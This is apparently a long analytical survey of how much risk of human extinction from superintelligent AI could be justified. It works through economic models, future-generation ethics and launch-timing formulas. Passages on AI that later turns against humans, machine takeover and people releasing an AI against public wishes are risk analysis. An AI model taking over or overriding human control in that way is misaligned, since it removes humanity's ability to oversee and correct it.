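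In his models, Jones equates a chance of extinction with a treatment that kills the same share of the people who take it, because the two look the same to any individual. He adds that many people feel they should not be treated alike, and that taking this feeling seriously could lead to more conservative limits on risk. People have good reason to feel this way, because survivors of the treatment can have children, finish what the dead had begun and remember them, while extinction leaves nobody to do so. A shared risk also raises a separate problem about consent, because people can refuse a treatment but cannot opt out of the risk.

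A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, used this difference to object to his argument. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than a deal that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the deal horrifying, but unlike the gamble, it guarantees that 240 million people survive to continue the human race. The commenter concluded that anyone who rejects the deal should reject the gamble too.

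If chance alone picks the survivors, each person has the same expected years of life under both options, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years comes to 42 expected years. If people knew in advance who would survive, the total would stay the same, but individual prospects would differ, and the 97% who would not survive would have every reason to refuse.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable", and that his later versions take account of other factors. He also suggested two differences between the options. Killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the results are equally good. A lottery also produces extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to even when everyone has the same chance.

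The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die has some force when a government decides not to stop AI research. It has less force when a company launches a system knowing that it will probably kill everyone, because the company would be causing the deaths. The appeal to equality is even weaker. In 97 cases out of 100, the gamble achieves equality by leaving everybody dead, and it is hard to see why that is better than leaving 3% of people alive.

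The commenter's argument also has a weakness. Suppose the deal killed only 10% of people, again at random, and gave everyone else 1,400 years. Each person's expected lifespan would rise from 40 years to 1,260, but most people would still regard the deliberate killing of 800 million people as an atrocity. A surgeon who offers a willing patient an operation with the same 10% risk of death does nothing similar. So our horror at the original deal comes largely from the killing, and we can learn little from it about what level of risk is too high.

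The gamble compares even worse with the deal on humanity's survival, which is certain under the deal but has only a 3% chance under the gamble. At a 97% risk, the gamble offers each person an expected gain of only two years. By the formula above, anyone who would give up a little more than two years of their own life for humanity to survive should turn the gamble down.

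## What if extra wealth is worth less and less?

Bostrom's thresholds are high because the main benefit he considers is extra years of life. Developers also promise great wealth, which may be worth much less to people who already live comfortably. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. His answers range from about 2% to nearly 100%, depending mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

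### The price of a year of life

Consumption is everything people use in order to live and enjoy themselves, from food to holidays, and utility is the value they get from it. Extra consumption, like extra years of life in Bostrom's calculations, has diminishing marginal utility, and Jones describes this with a standard formula:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1 − γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

Here *c* is a person's yearly consumption, measured so that the US average today is 1. The curvature, γ (gamma), controls how quickly extra consumption loses value. If consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half its previous value when γ = 1, a quarter when γ = 2 and an eighth when γ = 3. At γ = 1 the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, or logarithmic utility. The constant *ū* sets how good life is compared with death, which is assigned a value of zero.

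Jones chooses *ū* to match what people will pay for safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use roughly the same figure. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, that comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

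With that value and γ = 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*. A year of life is worth 6 units at today's average consumption, 6.9 units at ten times as much, and never more than 7. A utility function with a ceiling like this is called bounded. At γ = 3 the ceiling is 6.5. Infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than today at γ = 2, and a twelfth better at γ = 3. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, but it rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold to lift a year of life from 6 units to 10.

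### How long to run a dangerous machine

In the simpler of Jones's two models, an AI raises consumption at a rate *g* for as long as it runs, with a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, *T*, and then switches the AI off and keeps the higher consumption. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Expected utility is then proportional to the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the survivors:

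e<sup>−δ*T*</sup> × *u*(e<sup>*gT*</sup>)

Running the AI a little longer adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to the utility of each survivor, where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also costs δ × *u*(*c*), because there is a further chance δ of losing everything. Both effects last for the whole future, so the length of that future cancels out. Society should stop when gain and loss are equal, which happens when

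*u*(*c*) / [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g*/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and it starts at 6. Suppose that growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year. At first, the expected loss from the risk is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption. Growth adds 10%, so people should run the AI. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and life becomes more valuable by comparison. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss also reaches 10%, and they should stop.

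| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

People with logarithmic utility should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, which is about the present gap between the United States and the poorest countries. People with γ = 2 should stop using the AI after less than five years. Using it until then raises their expected utility from 6 units to only about 6.08, a gain of 1.4%.

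At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss in the first year would be worth 12% of a year's consumption and the gain only 10%, so nobody should switch the AI on, whatever their γ. The dividing line is a yearly risk of 1.67% (10% divided by 6). Below it, logarithmic utility strangely implies that people should accept a higher total risk when the AI is safer. As the yearly risk falls from 1.5% to 0.5%, the total risk they should accept rises from under 10% to 50%, because they should run the AI for 140 years instead of seven.

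The simple model also overstates AI's benefit by assuming that the economy would not grow without it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added ordinary growth of 2% a year outside the period of AI use and spread the risk over time. For people with nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15.

### Infinite wealth and a longer life

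In Jones's second model, the choice is permanent and the risk is immediate. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Successful AI either raises growth to 10% or brings a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. It may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200. The cutoff is the break-even risk, 1 − 1/*k*, with welfare discounted by 1% a year on top of the risk of dying.

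| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For people with γ = 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of at most 7.1%. It would raise the value of a year of life from 6 units to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if the baseline never improved. But ordinary growth would move people towards the same ceiling more slowly, and this halves the cutoff. Unlimited wealth therefore gives an upside ratio of about 1.08. A 10% risk requires a ratio of 1.11, so no amount of wealth would justify it.

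Halving the death rate is worth far more. By Jones's formula, it would justify a risk of about 26% at γ = 2 even if the AI added nothing to economic growth. This is because longer life is measured in the same units as extinction risk, and its value doesn't shrink the way the value of extra wealth, such as a tenth car, does. Apart from discounting, each extra year is worth about as much as the last because people can enjoy everything they already have for another year. In Jones's model, the value placed on the future falls by 2% a year, 1% for discounting and 1% for the risk of dying. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That upside ratio of 1.33 gives a break-even risk of 25%.

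The kind of upside therefore matters more than its size. An AI company that promises to make everybody a billionaire has a weaker case for taking a 10% risk than one that promises only to halve deaths from all causes. The value of longer life is limited too, because people discount the distant future. Even if AI abolished death and made everyone infinitely rich, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 54%.

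These cutoffs come from the 2023 working paper. The published version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024, *American Economic Review: Insights*), revised the second model to separate people's discounting of their own future from society's discounting of later generations. The slides for a later talk, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), list the published cutoffs as 33% for logarithmic utility and "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, with the latter rising to about 25% if AI halves the death rate. So the revision made wealth count for even less but left the value of longer life almost unchanged. In May 2024, SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* quoted Jones on the same jump, "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more".

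### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

The limit of 0.28% from Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* is much stricter than Jones's cutoffs. It comes from their preferred case, with a curvature of 1.5 and growth of 30% a year. They base the 30% on the historical growth of computing power, and argue that the economy could grow that fast only if AI took over the major decisions, because human decision-making would otherwise slow it down. Jones treats extinction as a single event at the start, but Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that serves human interests at first but later acts against them. At a curvature of 1.5, society should accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. Logarithmic utility lowers that to 42 years, which is a good reason to doubt it.

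Growiec and Prettner's limit is so low because they place such a high value on a year of life. They are not more averse to risk, since their preferred curvature is milder than the γ = 2 at which Jones accepts several per cent. Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption, a figure he takes from people's spending on safety and keeps fixed while he varies γ. Growiec and Prettner instead assign zero value to life at bare subsistence, and their published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. That gap makes a year of life enormously valuable, and more so the greater the curvature.

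| Curvature | Value of a year of life in their model, in years of consumption | Risk tolerated | Risk tolerated if a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The last column keeps their growth and discount rates and changes only the value of life. This raises the tolerable risk in their preferred case from 0.28% to 16%.

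Valuing a year of life at 430 years' consumption is hard to reconcile with how people behave. If average consumption is $40,000, that year is worth about $17 million. A worker with 40 years left would then demand an extra $69,000 to take a job with a one-in-10,000 chance of death, compared with $1,000 at the value Jones uses. Subsistence also cannot be as low as 1/47,000 of present consumption, because nobody could live on about a dollar a year. If it were 1/50 of present consumption, the maximum acceptable risk under their formula would be about 9%.

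They could reply that the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of all its members, so evidence about workers and seat belts understates how bad it would be. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give one reason to think so. People can partly or fully make up for their own mortality by having children, but nobody's children would survive extinction. This also weakens Jones's claim that longer life and extinction risk are in the same units, which is exactly true only for someone who cares about nothing beyond their own lifetime. But if humanity's survival has value of its own, a model should include that value as a separate quantity, so that people can debate it. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead gets its high value for survival from where it sets zero on the utility scale.

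### What people would pay to lower the risk

Both models can also estimate how much society should spend to make AI safer if it is coming anyway. Growiec and Prettner find that people with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They would start on an eighth of today's consumption, but because the economy grows by 30% a year, they would be back at today's level within seven years. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, they would give up a quarter of their consumption, which would set them back by about one year of growth.

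Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. In his main case, he assumes that AI carries a 1% extinction risk over the next ten years, that money could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the people alive now.

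Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it, and at least 1% in about two thirds. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones compares these amounts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

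Developers can also use this as a test: an AI system that adds a 1% risk of extinction has to give the average American benefits worth about $100,000 to break even. That is the dollar value of the five months of extra life that the simple formula requires at the same risk. Few products are worth that much to each person, so at a 1% risk the necessity claim holds if "large" means large in dollars.

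### How much depends on the assumptions

Jones reports results for γ at 1, 2 and 3, but much of the disagreement is about values between 1 and 2. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates of individual risk aversion that mostly put γ above 1, and choose 1.5. At that value, the formula in Jones's second model gives a cutoff of 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite consumption, without any medical benefit. Both cutoffs are within Hinton's range for the danger. A small error in γ could therefore change whether wealth alone justifies the risk. Economists estimate γ from ordinary choices about work, saving and insurance, which are weak evidence of how people would value consumption 50 times higher than today's.

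The same number has to describe how quickly extra money loses its value, how much people dislike gambling and how willing they are to wait. Growiec and Prettner admit that nobody knows whether one person's willingness to save is a good guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

A fixed ceiling on utility is also doubtful. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's objection that infinite wealth would buy a better life now than a thousand years ago, because people have since invented new medicines, foods and machines. If AI invented equally important new goods, the ceiling might rise. Raising it from 7 units to 8 would lift the cutoff for infinite wealth at γ = 2 from 7.1% to about 19%. The objection is strongest for goods that do something money cannot do today, so a cure for depression might raise the ceiling where a faster car would not.

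The value of life matters less, at least within the range Jones considers plausible. Valuing a life at $5 million would raise the cutoff from 7.1% to 12.5%, and valuing it at $15 million would lower the cutoff to 5%.

Jones fits his formula to an average American, and it gives implausible results for much poorer people. At γ = 2, it assigns negative utility to anyone living on less than a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which treats them as better off dead. At γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. A planner who applied the formula to the whole world with either value would count extinction as a benefit to a very large number of people, although nearly all of them want to live. The formula therefore cannot determine how much risk humanity as a whole should accept.

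Within the range where it applies, the diminishing value of wealth shows why people could disagree about AI even if they agreed on all the facts. Jones points out that an extra dollar matters more to the poor, so they have more reason to gamble for growth. At γ = 2, someone with half of average US consumption should be willing to start the AI in his simple model at a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone with twice the average should refuse at anything above 0.8%. Jones also told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. An entrepreneur with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a 35% chance of extinction for 10% growth, while a member of the public with γ = 2 would refuse anything above 5%. If both put the risk at 10%, the entrepreneur would build the system and the member of the public would want to stop it.

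## What changes when future generations count?

Jones's main model gives the distant future very little weight. The entire population 400 years from now counts for about a three-thousandth as much as everyone alive today. On the impersonal view, those people count in full, and so does everyone who might live after them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His thought experiment, which Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* reprints, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse than the step from peace to 99%, though most people think the opposite, because extinction would also prevent any future generations from existing. With today's population, a 99% death toll would leave 80 million survivors,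 who could rebuild within centuries and whose descendants might flourish for billions of years.

### Why a longer future calls for more caution

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. The supercluster has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives a second.

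Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up progress, even though they seem to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A delay would therefore use up only a tiny share of the future that extinction would eliminate. He calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

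The break-even formula gives the same result. Suppose the future will last a billion equally good years and AI would only bring its benefits a century sooner. Even if the century of waiting were worth nothing, success would add just a hundred good years to a billion, or one part in ten million. The break-even risk is then also one in ten million, and a 1% risk is 100,000 times too high. Most people now alive, however, have less than a century left, so the same delay would deprive them of everything AI could have given them.

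A more populous future does not strengthen the case for development, because it multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor. If the future lasted twice as long, the ratio would be even closer to 1, because the head start would be a smaller share of that future.

On these assumptions, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by as little as one in a million. Many people will find this hard to accept, because at the present rate more than six billion people would die during the delay, many of them from diseases that AI might have cured. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) raises a similar worry about the belief that extinction is the worst possible outcome. This belief seems to imply that humanity should survive even if survival makes life much worse for many people.

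Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks we should consider only the preferences of people now alive. He argues that everyone will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, so extinction only changes when people die. He also thinks it makes no sense to ask future people whether they accept the gamble, because the slightest change in the moment of conception would produce different people. He is right that no particular future person could complain of never existing. But extinction also prevents births, and a world without people can be worse than a world full of happy people even if it is worse for nobody. Decker gives non-existence a value of zero and thinks this favours building AI. The break-even formula also gives extinction a value of zero, but that is a great loss compared with a billion good years.

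Bostrom's 2026 paper is less of a reversal than shocked readers thought. In 2003 he wrote that someone who counts only existing people must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first. He also used the same figure, 40 years, for the life each person would lose to extinction.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) also counts anything that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. Never developing advanced technology could qualify. On the impersonal view, a tiny risk can therefore justify delaying superintelligence, while even a very large risk might not justify giving it up for ever. If humanity could achieve only 1% of its potential without superintelligence, the break-even risk for building it rather than never doing so would be 99%. If humanity could build it safely a century later,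 the break-even risk for building it now would again be about one in ten million.

### Benefits that last as long as the future

AI could justify a larger risk to future generations if it made humanity safer. With a vast future at stake, a head start adds almost nothing to the upside ratio, so the acceptable risk depends on humanity's total chance of survival. An AI that removed a 10% danger of extinction would still justify a risk of its own of up to 10%, but one that only cut the danger to 8% would justify a risk of up to about 2.2%. Someone who counts only existing people could accept more than that for longer lives, but on the impersonal view, a few extra decades for one generation are too small a benefit to matter.

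AI could also justify a larger risk by making the whole future better. A 10% improvement that lasted forever would give a break-even risk of 9%, however long the future was. But the improvement must be one that would never happen without AI. If AI cured cancer in 2035 and human scientists would have done so by 2135, generations after 2135 would gain nothing from the AI.

In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk. His main version uses a discount rate of 2%, meaning that the value placed on the future falls by 2% a year. Lowering that rate to 0.55% cuts the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. As the rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. Jones attributes this to the endless future at stake, but it also depends on ordinary economic growth, which would eventually bring people close to the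 same ceiling on well-being without AI. If the economy never grew without AI, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would stay at one in seven at any discount rate.

If AI also halves the death rate, the effect reverses and the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even at γ = 3. The value placed on the future falls by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it, which makes the future worth about 11 times as much. The increase is this large partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another example, he keeps the number of births constant and does not discount the future. Doubling the lifespan from 100 to 200 years then doubles the population, which justifies a risk of up to 50%.

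In both cases, Jones assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans a century later than AI would, the 50% limit would drop to about one in 20 million over a billion years. So a developer who cites longer lives as a benefit to all future generations has to show that people would never achieve them by other means.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks there is a lot of room for permanent improvement. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible value. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, and so would raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best.

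On those numbers, an AI that was certain to bring about the best feasible future unless it killed everyone would justify about a 90% risk of extinction. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2026) gives a range of 1% to 50% for the quality of a surviving future, and at the top of that range the same AI would justify a 50% risk. Nobody knows how to build such an AI, and MacAskill does not propose to gamble on one. He warns against committing to any particular vision of the ideal future, and would rather humanity reach a state where the risk of catastrophe is very low and people with different moral views can reflect before making major decisions.

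He also gives a reason to expect little from a future that begins with a reckless gamble. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and survival leads to a future worth 19% of the best possible one. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. The average of the two futures is 10%. But people who learn that only a successful intervention saved them from catastrophe should be 95% confident that their world is badly run, and so should expect a future worth only 1.9%. A developer in the badly run world who assumed an average future would overstate the value of success tenfold.

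### How long humanity can expect to last

All these calculations assume that humanity would last a very long time if AI did not destroy it. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction risk is high cannot easily assume this. Humanity can expect only four more centuries if the risk is 20% in every century, compared with nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

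When the expected future is only four centuries long, getting AI's benefits sooner matters again. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the coming century, so that century contributes 0.8 of the expected four, or a fifth. If AI would bring its benefits a century sooner, and a century without them would be worth nothing, the break-even risk is 20%. If life during the wait were half as good as life after success, the break-even risk would be 10%.

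Thorstad argues against the belief that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. In his simplest model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century of human life, because the risk returns in the next century.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an idea that Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, new technologies make the risk high now, but it will fall sharply if people learn to manage them. In Thorstad's comparison, someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend has good reason to put effort into surviving, but someone who faces it every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 160 centuries of human life, but the same cut is worth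 only a tenth of one century if the perils last 50 centuries.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. The best argument he finds for a fall comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who built a growth model in which richer people gain less from extra consumption and so should spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that the main risks come from new technology rather than consumption. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. Countries also prefer to let others pay for safety. He doesn't expect greater unity to be enough either. A country with 5% of the world's people that began to act for all of humanity would have at most twenty times as much reason to invest in safety, which he considers far too little.

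He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself would end the perils, which matters most for the decision to build it. If the risk would otherwise stay at 20% a century for ever, an AI that lowered it to 0.01% would lengthen humanity's expected future from four centuries to about 10,000 centuries. Almost any risk from building it would then be worth taking. But if the perils would end after two centuries anyway, humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving them without AI, and the break-even risk would be only 36%.

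| What a successful AI would do | Extinction risk without AI | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bring its benefits a century sooner | None for a billion years | 1 in 10 million |
| Bring its benefits a century sooner | 20% in every century | 20% |
| Make the whole future 10% better | Any level, if AI leaves it unchanged | 9% |
| Lower the risk to 0.01% a century | 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 36% |
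| Lower the risk to 0.01% a century | 20% in every century | 99.96% |

The first two rows show that Thorstad's argument can make haste look reasonable again, but only to someone who is nearly certain that the danger will never pass. A 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, instead of staying at 20%, raises the expected number of future centuries from four to about 84 and lowers the break-even risk for a century's head start from 20% to about 1%.

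### Whether machines could be our successors

Digital minds make up nearly all the lives in Bostrom's larger estimate, which is about 10<sup>16</sup> times the estimate for biological humans. If such minds can be happy, and their happiness counts as much as ours, an AI that killed every human might still leave a valuable future behind.

The forum essay *The standard case for delaying AI* uses this possibility against people who want to delay AI on utilitarian grounds. A utilitarian could consistently favour delay by assuming that AIs will have no morally valuable consciousness, or that misaligned AI will cause immense suffering. Without such an assumption, the essay argues, the usual case for delay depends on values that are not strictly utilitarian. In another post, *A reflection on the posts I have written*, the same writer expects advanced AIs to have minds at least as sophisticated as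 ours. If so, anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a mind works, rather than what it is made of, could hardly be confident that these AIs lack rich experiences.

If machines could build a valuable civilisation after a catastrophe, the acceptable risk rises by an amount that depends on the AI's benefit. For an AI that would make the whole future 10% better, the break-even risk is 9% if a catastrophe would leave nothing of value. It is 17% if there is an even chance that the machines' civilisation would be as valuable as ours, and if that were certain, no risk of human extinction would be too high. But for an AI that only brings its benefits a century sooner, the same even chance raises the limit from one in ten million to one in five million. A utilitarian who is unsure about the value of machine minds therefore still has a strong reason to be cautious.

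MacAskill adds that a machine takeover could be worse than ordinary extinction. If a pandemic killed everyone, another species might evolve intelligence, or aliens might settle our part of the universe. An AI without feelings could spread through space and take the resources they would have used.

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks objects to treating the replacement of humanity as a success, however happy the machines might be. He warns that some people who build AI might accept this outcome. Utilitarians could favour AIs that turn resources into happiness more efficiently than people do, while accelerationists value intelligence itself and see smarter machines as our rightful heirs. Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior,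 and about 5% because it would be fitter to survive.

Those are one researcher's estimates, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the utilitarians he names want humanity to die out, but he fears that they would accept a risk of it. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control, some of these utilitarians might release an AI whose judgement they trusted more. The essay shows that total utilitarianism can recommend such a choice, but it gives much less evidence that people in AI companies would make it.

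Thinkers in this tradition have some answers in their own work. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive the rest. Hendrycks likens the human share to a terrarium, but on Bostrom's 2003 figures, a ten-thousandth of the supercluster would contain a billion stars. Hendrycks's better objection is that nobody could guarantee the split. MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement that Hendrycks criticises, says he does not think people should always maximise the good by whatever means. He also lists humanity's permanent loss of power among the catastrophes to avoid.

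One can also accept the utilitarian reasoning and refuse to act on it. *Why I am not a successionist* grants that utilitarians should be content for an AI to replace us if it maximised value. The writer still opposes it because they prefer their own kind, a preference they compare to loving their family. An impersonal calculation leaves this preference out, but many people share it, and for them no number of happy machines could make up for the end of humanity.

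The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the debate over machine successors hides a more common view. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject AIs that would simply replace us, but want to replace our biological species with transformed versions of themselves, merged with machines or uploaded to computers. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compares this ambition to twentieth-century eugenics. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us.

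Torres holds, with some qualifications, that human extinction would be bad only because of the suffering it caused and the lives it cut short. On that view, the calculation leaves out both the loss of a billion future years and a paradise of digital minds. It includes only the people alive at the time, as Bostrom's 2026 paper does. So anyone who shares Torres's view needs a reason other than the loss of future generations to reject Bostrom's high thresholds, such as doubt about the promised benefits or an objection to imposing the risk.

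### If the future holds great suffering

Bostrom assumed in 2003 that future lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to settle the galaxies could probably also give its members decent lives. But it might not choose to. For example, a government or company could run billions of digital workers in misery because that was cheaper, or because nobody believed the workers could feel anything.

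MacAskill likewise assumes that the expected value of a surviving future is positive. If it were negative, raising the chance of survival would do harm. For example, suppose the future has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being full of suffering. Its expected value is negative if the bad future is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness would also assign a negative value to a future in which one life in ten was miserable.

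Even a person who expects the future to be good on average should care whether AI makes terrible outcomes more likely. Suppose an AI would probably make the whole future 10% better, but had a 1% chance of leading instead to a future 50 times as bad as the baseline is good. Even if the AI could not cause extinction, the future with it would be worth only 59% of the baseline on average, so building it would be a mistake. But if the baseline already carried that 1% chance and AI would remove it, the break-even risk would be 51%, even if AI improved nothing else. There is no reliable estimate of either probability, although Forethought's introduction says that preventing suffering on this scale might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on how much anyone can do about it.

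## Could the benefits be had later, or from safer systems?

Almost nobody wants humanity to give up superintelligence for ever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). People who decline a dangerous system today can still build a safer version later, or build something else, so building now should usually be compared with those alternatives rather than with never building. An upside counts in favour of building now only to the extent that it exceeds what the best alternative offers.

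The risk worth accepting depends heavily on what launching now is compared with. In Bostrom's simplest model, a life of 1,400 years justifies a 97% risk because the alternative is 40 years. If people could instead wait ten years and then launch at a 5% risk, on his assumptions about 22% of them would die while waiting, but the average person could still expect about 1,045 years of life. Launching now would beat that only if the risk were below 25%. A larger benefit would barely raise this limit, because people who wait could get the same benefit. Even if success brought eternal life, the limit would rise only to 26%.

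### When another year is worth the wait

Suppose that a launch today carries a 20% risk, that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that 2.5% of people die each year. Launching today gives each person an 80% chance of living to see a success. If the launch is delayed a year, 97.5% of people survive the wait and the launch has an 82% chance of success, so each person's chance is just under 80%, about the same as launching today.

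In general, waiting pays as long as the yearly fall in risk, in percentage points, is greater than the share of people who die multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. At a 50% risk, a year of research removes five points and costs 1.25, so people should wait. At a 5% risk it removes half a point and costs about 2.4, so they should launch. Bostrom's exact version puts the best moment where the risk has fallen to

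*p*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

As before, *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a success, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year). In the example, *p*\* is 18.6%, and research would lower the risk to that level in about eight months. Even if success abolished death (*m*<sub>1</sub> = 0), *p*\* would be only 19%. So if a year's wait removes a tenth of the risk, no benefit is large enough to justify launching at a risk much above 19%, at least for people who value all their years equally.

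Damon Binder stated the underlying rule in a 2021 essay, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Bostrom cites. Binder weighed the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence against the background risk humanity faces each year it waits. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success falls to the level of the yearly background risk. If the background risk is human extinction rather than individual deaths, it is much lower and the wait is much longer. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, with the same safety progress as before, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%.

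Bostrom counts only the years of people alive today, and his delays are much shorter:

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

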